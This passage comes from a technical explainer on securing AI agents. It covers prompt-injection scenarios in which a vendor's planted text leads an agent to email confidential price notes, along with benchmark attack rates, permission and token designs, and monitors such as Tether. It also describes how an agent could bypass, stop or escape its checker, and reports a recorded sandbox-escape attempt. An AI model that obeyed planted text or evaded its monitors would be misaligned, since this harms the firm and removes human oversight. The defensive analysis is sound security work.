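This means the new policy allows no call that the old one blocks. Every other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. The vendor's text may lead the model to propose emailing an outsider, but the proposal then has to wait for approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

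The set can still be wrong from the start. Dana might approve `send_email` to any address because the agent hasn't looked up the recipient yet, in which case the set already includes the attacker's address.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted injections, and on ASB, a similar benchmark with ten scenarios. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies.

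| Benchmark | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, all approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, all approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by hand | 0% |

On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

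The main results, 1.0% and 3.9%, come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore stopped nothing in those runs, since it only helps when a reviewer is willing to refuse an expansion. The figures measure how well GPT-4o writes policies, and they would probably change with another model. The 0% result assumes a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow money transfers without a fixed recipient. A busy employee would probably do worse, though they would have little to review, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

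GPT-4o is old, and fewer attacks succeed against newer models even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the policy updates, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Such attacks need only the permissions the task requires, so no policy of this kind can stop them. The vendor could likewise plant text that makes Dana's summary too flattering.

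A firm can also set fixed rules in Progent that apply to all tasks. Progent evaluates these first and consults the task's policy only about calls that they neither allow nor forbid. The task's policy rightly can't override what the firm forbids, but it also can't narrow what the firm allows, which is a drawback. If the fixed rules let agents read the whole purchasing folder, an agent can read the price notes even when the task's policy names only the vendor's offer. In Cedar, a forbid policy for that task would block access to the notes.

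### Documents the agent may read

Many agents find documents by searching. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program looks for passages relevant to a request and adds the best matches to the model's input. An ordinary search ranks passages by relevance and ignores who may read them. A safe search returns a passage *d* for user *u* and query *q* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and permit(*u*, *d*)

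where *θ* is the minimum relevance.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a permission check with 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. They ran 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's material. Without the check, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage; with it, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, of which 62–80% retrieved forbidden passages without the check and none with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while a reply from the model took several seconds.

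The high rates are unsurprising, since the best match for a question about engineering is usually an engineering document. The zeros occur because the filter uses the identity in the login token, which no wording of the prompt can change.

Arceo and Narsing counted the passages the search returned, whether or not the model repeated them, because they assume a model may leak anything it receives. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives some support for this caution. It tested whether assistants would keep their owner's protected facts from people who shouldn't have them. When an assistant kept a secret, it was generally because it didn't have the fact. With one search method, the conversation containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the questions. The prompts stated no rule for individual facts, so the test doesn't show how well a model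 follows an explicit one. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) adds that a model has no built-in notion of who is asking, and may answer the same question differently when it is reworded.

The program could also search all documents, then remove forbidden passages before passing the results to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and the weakest. It instead recommends permission labels that the database checks during the search, with separate indexes for the most sensitive documents.

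Filtering results after a search can make the search useless even if nothing leaks. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Other departments' passages had filled the candidate list, and the filter then removed them.

A late filter is also easier to get wrong. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared a filter in application code with one inside the database. A bug in the application filter leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries, while the database filter leaked nothing. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) found that late filters can fail to isolate data when users are allowed to write their own complex database queries, and that separate indexes prevent this.

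*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a much higher figure from a study by Namboothiri, in which filtering after the search exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing, so one study probably counts exposure before the filter and the other after it. The survey also warns that reports of zero leakage usually depend on clean permission labels. If somebody mislabels the price notes "all staff", all of these filters will let them through.

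### One call, two meanings

Filtering by Dana's permissions doesn't keep the price notes out of the agent's emails, because Dana is allowed to read them, even if the recipient isn't. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers this kind of case, an assistant that drafts replies to people other than its user.

Checking the recipient's address isn't enough either. Sam works in the firm's warehouse and is in the staff directory. The agent proposes this call:

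```
send_email(to="sam@firm.example",
           body="The most we can pay for the pumps is €48,000.")
```

In one case, the agent took the figure from a budget notice the firm had sent to all staff, and the email is harmless. In another, there was no such notice and the agent took the figure from the confidential price notes, so the email is a leak. The call, Dana's identity and Sam's directory entry are the same in both cases, and P1 allows both emails. A stricter version of P1 might block both, but no rule that uses only these facts can allow one and block the other.

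What differs is the text the agent read earlier. The Cedar policies in AWS's service can't refer to that, since the only context they receive is the call's own arguments. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar is stateless by design, which limits its use where the order of actions matters. The firm's program can keep the record itself, however, and pass it to Cedar with each request:

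```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"send_email",
    resource
)
when { context.opened_price_notes };
```

This rule blocks the leak. It still allows the harmless email, provided the agent hasn't opened the notes for some other reason. After the agent opens them, the rule blocks every later email in the session, even harmless ones. To allow those, the program would have to determine which of the texts the agent read had influenced each email's body.

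## Delegated authority and approval

The Cedar rule P1 names Dana as the person asking, but the agent sends the email. The firm needs to keep three things apart:

- Dana's identity, which Dana proves by logging in
- the agent's own identity, which its program proves with separate credentials
- the permissions Dana has handed over for this task, such as reading the vendor's offer and emailing a summary.

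If the agent logs in as Dana, it can do everything Dana can, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted. If all agents share one service account, the mail server can't determine which employee an agent is sending an email for.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to separate them using existing standards. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. After version 03 was published on July 6, 2026, the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs adopted the draft, and by September 9 the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. The draft is still a work in progress, and its requirements bind only people who choose to implement it.

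Under the draft, every agent has exactly one identifier and a cryptographic credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys (passwords for programs) because these keys usually stay valid for a long time and don't show who is using them.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

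The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write. The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one a particular write relied on. Hardy proposed capabilities, which are references that name a file and also carry the right to use it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass to the compiler.

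A document agent can become a confused deputy in two ways. In the first, Sam from the warehouse asks it to summarise the purchasing folder. If the agent reads files through a service account that can open every folder, Sam gets the price notes. The firm can prevent this by checking Sam's permissions as well as the agent's. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, sets an upper limit for each task:

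*A*(task) = *A*(template) ∩ *A*(user) ∩ *A*(agent)

Here *A* is a set of allowed actions, and the template lists the actions this kind of task needs. The owners of the files and services can restrict the result further. Sam can't open the purchasing folder, so an agent working for Sam can't either.

In the second case, the vendor uses a planted sentence to instruct the agent to email the price notes. Checking identities doesn't prevent this, because Dana is allowed to read the notes, but a template that covers only the vendor's offer stops the agent from accessing them.

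### From Dana's consent to a token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the permission, called a grant, and the program carries proof of it in an access token. For a user who delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend this sequence:

1. The agent's program opens the authorization server's page in Dana's browser. Its request lists the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
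2. Dana signs in, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server returns a code to the program through the browser.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token, and proves its own identity with its own credentials.
5. The program attaches the token to each request it sends to the mail service.
6. The mail service checks the token before doing anything.

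A token for the document agent could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | dana | The user the agent is working for |
| `client_id` | document-agent | The agent |
| `aud` | mail.firm.example | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | email:send | What the agent may do there |
| `exp` | 10:10 today | When the token expires |

If the server signed the token, the mail service can verify the signature itself. Otherwise it queries the server to check whether the token is valid. It then checks that `aud` names the mail service, that the token hasn't expired and that the scope covers sending email.

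These checks leave a lot undecided. For example, the scope `email:send` doesn't name a recipient, so a token that allows sending Dana's summary also allows sending the price notes to Lee. Kasselman and colleagues expect the receiving service to combine the token with other rules, such as the Cedar policies for single actions.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The current specification took effect on July 28, 2026.

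Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the tool server the role that the mail service has above. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and tools that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment instead. If a tool server on the web adopts the rules, the agent's program must name that server whenever it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different service.

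If the firm connects the agent to a calendar tool that an attacker controls, the attacker receives the agent's calendar token. The mail service refuses that token if the attacker tries it there, because the token's `aud` (audience) field names the calendar. This protection depends on the authorization server writing the correct audience into its tokens.

A tool server that calls another service must get a separate token for it and must not pass on the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also covers a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a tool server uses one fixed ID to connect many programs to an outside service. An attacker with a stolen authorization code could then get a token without the user's consent. To prevent this, the server must get the user's consent for each newly registered program before forwarding its request.

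The protocol is less strict about how permissions grow. If the agent's token doesn't cover an operation, the tool server should refuse and list the scopes it needs. The agent's program then requests a new token with

*S*(new) = *S*(old) ∪ *S*(needed)

This spares Dana from approving the old scopes again, but the token can gain permissions all day. Progent's rule for automatic updates, by contrast, only lets permissions shrink. Silverlock would keep any request for more permissions within the limit set at the start of the task, so a task that needs to exceed that limit would have to start again with a new authorization. This is safer for an agent that reads strangers' documents, but it will interrupt people more often.

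### Guidance from NIST

US government guidance on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST published this concept paper as an initial draft on February 5 and took comments until April 2. It has followed with a series of blog posts, beginning with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) on August 27 and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on October 27.

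On September 15, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so a firm can use them for its agents now, but they don't cover which permissions an agent should have.

### Passing authority to another agent

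Suppose the vendor's offer is in Italian, and Dana's agent asks a translation agent for help. The translation agent needs to read one file and has no reason to send email. Each delegation should satisfy

*A*(second agent) ⊆ *A*(first agent)

and usually the second set should be much smaller. If the first agent forwards its own token, the two sets are equal, and the mail service can't tell which agent is using it.

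OAuth has a procedure called token exchange for this. The first agent's program presents its token to the authorization server and requests another with a narrower scope and a different audience. Silverlock points out that the new token can have an `act` field that identifies the current agent, with the earlier agents nested inside it. A reader of the logs can then see that the translation agent worked for the document agent, which worked for Dana.

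Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token's permissions are a subset of the original's, because the authorization server's policy determines what the new token allows. The firm has to put that restriction into the policy and test it.

For a single transaction, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a narrower credential called a transaction token. If a purchasing service passes a €45,000 payment through several internal programs, the token can include that amount and a unique transaction number. An attacker who finds the token in a log can't use it to pay €90,000 or to start another payment.

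Silverlock finds that existing standards handle a single delegation better than a chain of delegations or several people's permissions at once. IETF (2026) mailing-list threads from early September include a proposal for verifiable delegation that narrows along a chain of agents, and a long discussion of how to tie OAuth permissions to the exact arguments of a tool call.

### Credentials the model never sees

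The program adds the token just before it contacts the mail service, so the model's tool call doesn't include it. Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model access to any credentials. If the token were in the model's input, the vendor could ask the model, in the planted sentence, to copy the token into an email. The vendor could then use it from another computer, bypassing the checks in the firm's program.

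Tokens can also leak through log files and crash reports. A thief who steals a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it, whereas a stolen API key that the firm replaces once a year could work for months. Short lifetimes also help when Dana changes departments, because the agent loses its old access within minutes if the server checks Dana's permissions at each renewal. They protect less against theft if the program stores a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, where the same thief can find it.

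Silverlock's design also ties each token to a secret key that the program holds, so a stolen token is useless by itself. The existing standard for this, DPoP, requires the program to prove with every request that it has the key. The proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the tool's arguments.

Hiding the token limits theft, but the vendor can still benefit from the token indirectly. If the planted sentence causes the model to propose an email, the program will attach a valid token to that email.

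### What makes an approval valid

The firm may want a person to approve each risky email, such as one to a vendor. An approval is valid if an authenticated person with the right to approve gave it before the action and it covers the exact arguments of the call.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example policy for a document agent. Every external email with an attachment needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. A grant the agent obtained for itself doesn't count.

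For Dana's agent, the process could cover the text of the email as well:

1. The program freezes the proposed call and computes *h* = hash(tool, recipients, text, attachments).
2. The authorization server shows Dana the recipients, text and attachments, outside the agent's own window.
3. Dana signs in and approves, and the server issues a grant that contains *h* and expires after a few minutes.
4. The mail gateway computes the hash of the email it is about to deliver. It sends the email only if the hash matches a grant that is still valid and unused.

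If the agent changes "€45,000" to "€48,000" after Dana's approval, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the email. Marking each grant as used stops the agent from sending the same email again.

Many agents instead show a question such as "Send this email?" in their own chat window. The agent's program draws that window and records the click, so a faulty or compromised program can show one email and send another. If the model wrote the description of the email, the vendor's text may have influenced it. The click also doesn't prove who was at the keyboard, and the mail service can't independently confirm that anyone clicked.

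Kasselman and colleagues state that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and Zhao quotes the same words from the working group's version. The agent's program has to turn the click into a grant from the authorization server. One way to do this is CIBA, a protocol in which the server asks Dana to approve through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when a task needs approval partway through.

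The IETF draft doesn't require an approval to cover exact arguments. A grant to send any email for the next hour could meet its rules, even though Dana would not know what the agent would send. In Zhao's example, the stricter requirement comes from the firm's own policy.

### Approval fatigue

A valid approval shows what Dana agreed to, but not whether Dana read it. Silverlock warns that asking a person to approve every step leads to fatigue and reflexive clicking, but gives no figures. The best-known measurements come from phones and web browsers. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. Just 3% of their online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

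Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, is more encouraging. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. Design and context seem to affect whether people heed a warning, so they don't inevitably ignore them all. Neither study involved agents, however, and people may pay less attention to an email that looks like routine work than to a full-page malware warning.

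When attacks are rare, people find it hard to keep reading approval requests carefully. Suppose an employee reviews ten calls a day, and one call in 10,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful call about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. Until then, approving every call without reading it will cause no harm.

The firm can reduce the number of approval requests by letting fixed rules decide ordinary cases and asking people only about exceptions. Planning a task in advance can reduce it further. Zhao's policy also lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. This saves clicks and keeps the approval exact, provided the person sees the whole list. A blanket approval for "all emails to this vendor" would save more clicks, but it would also cover the price notes.

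### Authorization on another host

In the designs so far, Dana's approval at the start can cover many later actions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a system that instead checks the user's identity on every message. The system runs on a separate computer, where the agent has no credentials to change the rules.

Each user has a secret key. When a user sends the agent a message, their software uses the key to compute a tag, a kind of signature, over the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use random number and the time. The gateway, a program on a separate computer, rejects messages with wrong tags, reused numbers or times more than five minutes off. Every tool call must then refer to the session's latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies rules based on the sender's role, the call's arguments and the number of recent calls.

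This stops somebody in a shared chat from getting Dana's permissions by typing "Dana has approved this". The gateway can also hold the passwords and keys that tools need, and add them to a call only after allowing it.

Kodathala first measured how well 15 models resisted eight attacks without the gateway, running each attack five times. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 100% for Claude Fable 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A content filter flagged only four of the attacks, because they read like normal requests from the wrong person.

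With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this is no surprise, since the rules denied the dangerous tools to the person asking. A comparison on nine other cases says more about the value of checking identity:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Identity checked on every message, plus rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

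The first two designs differed on five cases, all of which involved someone posing as another user. Rules that check only arguments must either permit a tool for everyone or block it for everyone. The comparison used Kodathala's own simplified versions of the rival designs, and delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine, so their zero result is a poor guide to how they perform in practice.

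Identity checks did nothing in the test closest to Dana's case, AgentDojo's banking tasks, because the planted text acts through the real user's account. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack with each of two models. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, though the models did make seven calls that the attacker wanted. The gateway blocked all seven because its rules listed approved payees. The same list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

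Kodathala reports that a decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds when evaluated on the gateway. Contacting another computer would normally take longer, but still much less time than the model's reply, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

The tag proves that Dana wrote "summarise the vendor's offer and email it to me". It doesn't cover the tool calls that follow, so it can't replace approval of the exact email. The model can also bypass the gateway, as it did when Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on.

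## Where the check has to sit

Complete mediation requires that no action take effect without passing the check, and achieving it depends mostly on where the check sits. For example, if Dana's agent can run shell commands to convert files between formats, it can also run a script that sends an email without passing a check on `send_email`.

Dana asks the agent to email the vendor's offer to Sam in the warehouse, with `offer.pdf` attached. The firm could check this email in five places:

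| Position | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's program | Dana's session, the recipient, the text and the file name | Emails that a script sends by itself |
| Proxy between the agent and its tools | The call's arguments and the caller's token | Scripts and built-in tools that don't use the proxy |
| Operating-system sandbox | Which process opened `offer.pdf` and connected to the mail server | The recipient, and whom the agent is working for |
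| Network gateway | The destination, and the message if the gateway can decrypt it | Which task caused the connection |
| Mail server | The finished message with all its recipients and attachments | Data that leaves by another route, such as a web upload |

### What each position has to trust

A wrapper is the easiest check to build and has the most information about Dana's request. But the firm has to trust the whole agent program, because the wrapper shares the program's memory and credentials. ARMO, a security vendor, points out that if the agent starts a second process with its own connection, the wrapper will report that the rules were enforced when they weren't. A wrapper is a reasonable choice for an agent that can't run code.

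A proxy runs as a separate program, so a fault in the agent's program can't alter it. AWS's service for agents and Kodathala's gateway both work this way. The firm has to trust the proxy and whatever forces calls to go through it. If the mail tool also accepts calls directly from the agent, the agent can bypass the proxy. The firm can prevent this by giving the mail tool's password only to the proxy.

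The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or a connection, including requests from scripts. A sandbox that uses the kernel's controls therefore covers code that the wrapper and the proxy miss, though the firm has to trust the kernel. But the kernel would record the same file access and connection if the agent emailed the offer to a competitor. *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents*, from another vendor, Tigera, argues that firms need both a gateway and kernel controls because the kernel can't take identity or delegation into account. Tigera writes its rules once in Cedar and translates them for the kernel. This saves work and keeps the two sets of rules consistent, but it doesn't give the kernel the information it lacks.

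A network gateway covers both scripts and tools if the agent's machine has no other way out. But all the firm's email goes to the same mail server, so a rule about network destinations can't distinguish an email to Sam from one to the vendor. To see the recipient, the gateway has to decrypt the message, and the firm must then trust it with everything else in the traffic. If many agents share a machine, the gateway may not be able to determine whose agent opened a connection. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design with a separate virtual machine for each user, which would let the gateway identify the user.

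The mail server is the best place for a rule such as "no attachments to outsiders". It has the final list of recipients, including the current members of a mailing list, and the rule holds whichever program sends the message. The firm has to trust the server and the identity in the caller's token, but none of the code on the agent's machine. However, the server can't stop a script from uploading the offer to a website. The file store could deny the agent access to the file, but it can't control where the contents go once the agent has them.

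The positions work best together. The sandbox can block every connection except the one to the proxy, and the mail server can refuse mail from anyone but the proxy. A script that tries to send email directly then fails to connect, and the proxy, which has access to the recipient and the user's identity, allows or blocks emails sent through it.

### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents, combines positions in roughly this way. NVIDIA (2026) lists four components:

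- The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts the files and processes it can use.
- The supervisor runs separately from the sandbox, checks outbound requests and controls access to credentials.
- The gateway is a management server that starts and stops sandboxes and distributes their policies.
- The policy prover checks whether the permissions in a policy stay below a ceiling that the organisation has set.

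According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the kernel's controls stay in force when the agent runs generated code or starts other programs, and all network access passes through the supervisor. The agent's conversion script would therefore need the supervisor's permission to reach a mail server. NVIDIA pairs each permitted destination with the programs that may contact it, and blocks every other connection by default. The firm could let its mail program reach the mail server but block Python from doing so. The agent could still send unauthorized mail if it can run the mail program with any arguments.

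The supervisor can look inside some kinds of traffic, including ordinary web requests and the Model Context Protocol, so it can allow a read and block a write through the same service. AISI's cybersecurity exercise did not distinguish reads from writes.

OpenShell prevents only the leaks that its policy rules out, so NVIDIA's claim that agents under it cannot leak private data "even if compromised" is too strong. If the policy lets the agent read the price notes and email the vendor, the agent can email the notes to the vendor. NVIDIA also offers monitoring on a separate network processor, which it says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That could limit further damage, but it wouldn't recall an email already sent.

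### Tether

A sandbox sees a stream of low-level events, while the firm's rules are about documents and recipients. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, published in November by a team mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, try to close this gap for agents that run shell commands. Reading a command isn't enough to know what it will do, since `python convert.py` could do almost anything. Running it to find out may be too late. Tether runs it in a way that the system can undo:

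1. It starts the command in a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, and sends network traffic through a local proxy that holds each request.
3. It translates these events into 11 kinds of action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
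4. A policy engine written in Lean evaluates each action.
5. If the engine allows them all, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Network requests can't wait until the command ends, because a program often needs the reply to continue. Tether therefore holds each request and decides whether to forward it based on what the command has done so far. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard the file changes but can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

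The engine also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. Suppose the price notes are "Sensitive" and `report.txt` is "Public". The agent uploads `report.txt` to an outside site, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the price notes over `report.txt`, and the label moves with the contents. When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether blocks it.

The translation deliberately overestimates data flow. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated. A search through every file on the disk counts as reading all the secret ones, and Tether then blocks what follows.

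Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the engine in Lean, including that adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's denial and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy in their experiments, including that data labelled "Secret" never leaves the local network. These proofs hold for sequences of any length, but they cover only the 11 abstract actions. If Tether misses a system call and leaves out a `copy`, secret data can leave the network even though the proof is correct.

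To look for such mistakes, they generated file operations with known data flows, ran them in many ways, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the faults the tests revealed. This result is encouraging, but a different attacker might find other faults.

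The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. The agents do system administration and software engineering, and sometimes also carry out a hidden attack. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues gave the same runs to Anthropic's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 judging the commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
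| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention. Another 17 came from broad file searches and 7 from contacting undeclared sites. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a judge that receives only the command line.

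The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace and interpret every action. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can currently block but not follow. It also excludes attacks visible only in the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. For this reason, Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as beyond what any formal monitor can handle. Auto mode can at least attempt such cases, so the table leaves out the cases where a model is most useful.

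The false-alarm rate may also be optimistic. Sistla and colleagues had a model draft the policy, tried it on benchmark runs and revised it until it stopped blocking too many harmless runs. A firm that writes a policy for its own work will probably see more false alarms at first.

For Dana's email, Tether would detect that a script had read `offer.pdf` and contacted a mail server. It probably wouldn't identify Sam's address, because the current version decrypts traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. The firm would still need a check at the proxy or the mail server.

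### Keeping the agent away from its checker

All these designs assume that the agent can't change the checker. Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole policy and controls every command but can't alter the monitor or its rules. Their threat model excludes escapes from the sandbox, although Anthropic has recorded a model attempting one.

The firm has to protect more than the policy file. An agent with administrator rights could stop the checker or restart it with different settings. An agent that can edit the program's startup files could remove the wrapper before the next run. An agent that has the mail server's password can bypass the checker by using a script to log in directly. The checker should run under a different account, preferably on a different machine, and the agent should not have write access to anything the checker loads.

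NVIDIA locks OpenShell's file and process rules when a sandbox starts, but lets administrators change the network rules while the agent is running. This helps when a task needs a new site, but anyone who can send such a change can widen the agent's access. NVIDIA's workspace design also uses signed policies so that a checker can reject an edited policy file, but this protection fails if the agent can reach the signing key.

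OpenShell also keeps real credentials outside the sandbox. The agent's program gets a placeholder, which is useless to an outsider who obtains it. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real credential only after the request has passed the checks, and only for authorised destinations.

### The action checked and the action executed

A checker can approve a harmless action and the program can then execute a different one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For example, the wrapper approves an email to Sam with `offer.pdf` attached. Before the mail library opens the file, a script replaces its contents with the price notes. The recipient and file name still match the approval, but Sam receives notes that include the firm's top price.

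To prevent this, the program should read the attachment once, keep the contents where the agent can't change them, and check and send that copy. A file name or a mailing-list address is only a reference, and what it refers to can change after the check.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, extends to every action the kind of hash that can tie Dana's approval to an exact email:

1. The program rewrites the proposed call in a standard form and computes its hash.
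2. The checker evaluates the call against the policy and the recorded state.
3. If the policy permits the call, the checker signs a permit that contains the hash, the version of the policy and a fingerprint of the state.
4. The component that sends the email accepts only a valid, unexpired permit for that exact hash.

If somebody tightens the policy between steps 3 and 4, the old permit no longer works.

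The standard form keeps trivial differences from changing the hash. In Fatmi's example, three versions of an email produce the same hash, even though one has its fields in a different order and another has an extra space at the end of the text. This is safe only if the program then sends the standard form, not the original. Otherwise, two emails that differ in something the standard form leaves out could share a permit.

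Fatmi tested the system on a single workstation. None of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to use a permit for a different action. In another test, the system received a million copies of one request and never executed it twice. This protects Sam from getting the same email twice after a network error, but the firm would have to add a unique number to each request if it wanted to send the same reminder again.

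Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which doesn't fit the description of the system as impossible to bypass. Coverage is defined as the share of attempts that didn't run without a valid permit, so, taken literally, the figure means that seven actions in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose during the test, but a guarantee of complete mediation should hold for those too.

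### When the checker is unavailable

When a checker crashes or takes too long to respond, a system fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action through. The code that calls the checker has to determine which happens, because a crashed or stalled checker can't.

The check's placement affects how easily a system fails closed. If a proxy is the only route to the mail server, no email can leave while the proxy is down. A wrapper is riskier because if the checking function crashes and the surrounding program catches the error and carries on, the email goes out unchecked. In Tether, file changes reach the real disk only after approval, so a crash before approval should leave them in the scratch directory.

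The system also needs a rule for checks that time out. When Tether took too long during the evaluation, Sistla and colleagues counted the run as allowed. Only one attack timed out, and Tether had already blocked it by then. A firm that allowed commands in live use when their checks timed out would give attackers a reason to submit commands that take a long time to analyse.

Fatmi's system can also defer an action. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, it denied or deferred every action. Deferral suits Dana's email, which can usually wait ten minutes. The program should evaluate the email again before sending it, since Sam may have left the firm or somebody may have changed the policy in the meantime.

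Failing closed means that one broken checker can stop every agent in the firm. Running a second copy of the checker is a better remedy than letting emails through unchecked. The firm could still make exceptions for harmless actions, such as reading the public holiday calendar, provided it lists them in advance. It should also switch the checker off from time to time to test whether an email gets out.

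## Contracts around a model call

A model's reply can take effect even when it contains no tool call for a checker to intercept. Suppose the document agent's program asks a model for the total price in the vendor's offer and uses the number to decide whether a manager must sign the order. A wrong number can let an expensive order through unsigned. A contract covers such steps by setting conditions on the call and on the reply.

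### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The idea is much older than language models. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for proving what a program does. Its basic statement, in today's notation, is

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

If the precondition *P* is true when the command *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards. For a function that reads the total from an order form with a fixed layout, *P* could be that the total field contains a number, and *Q* that the function returns that number.

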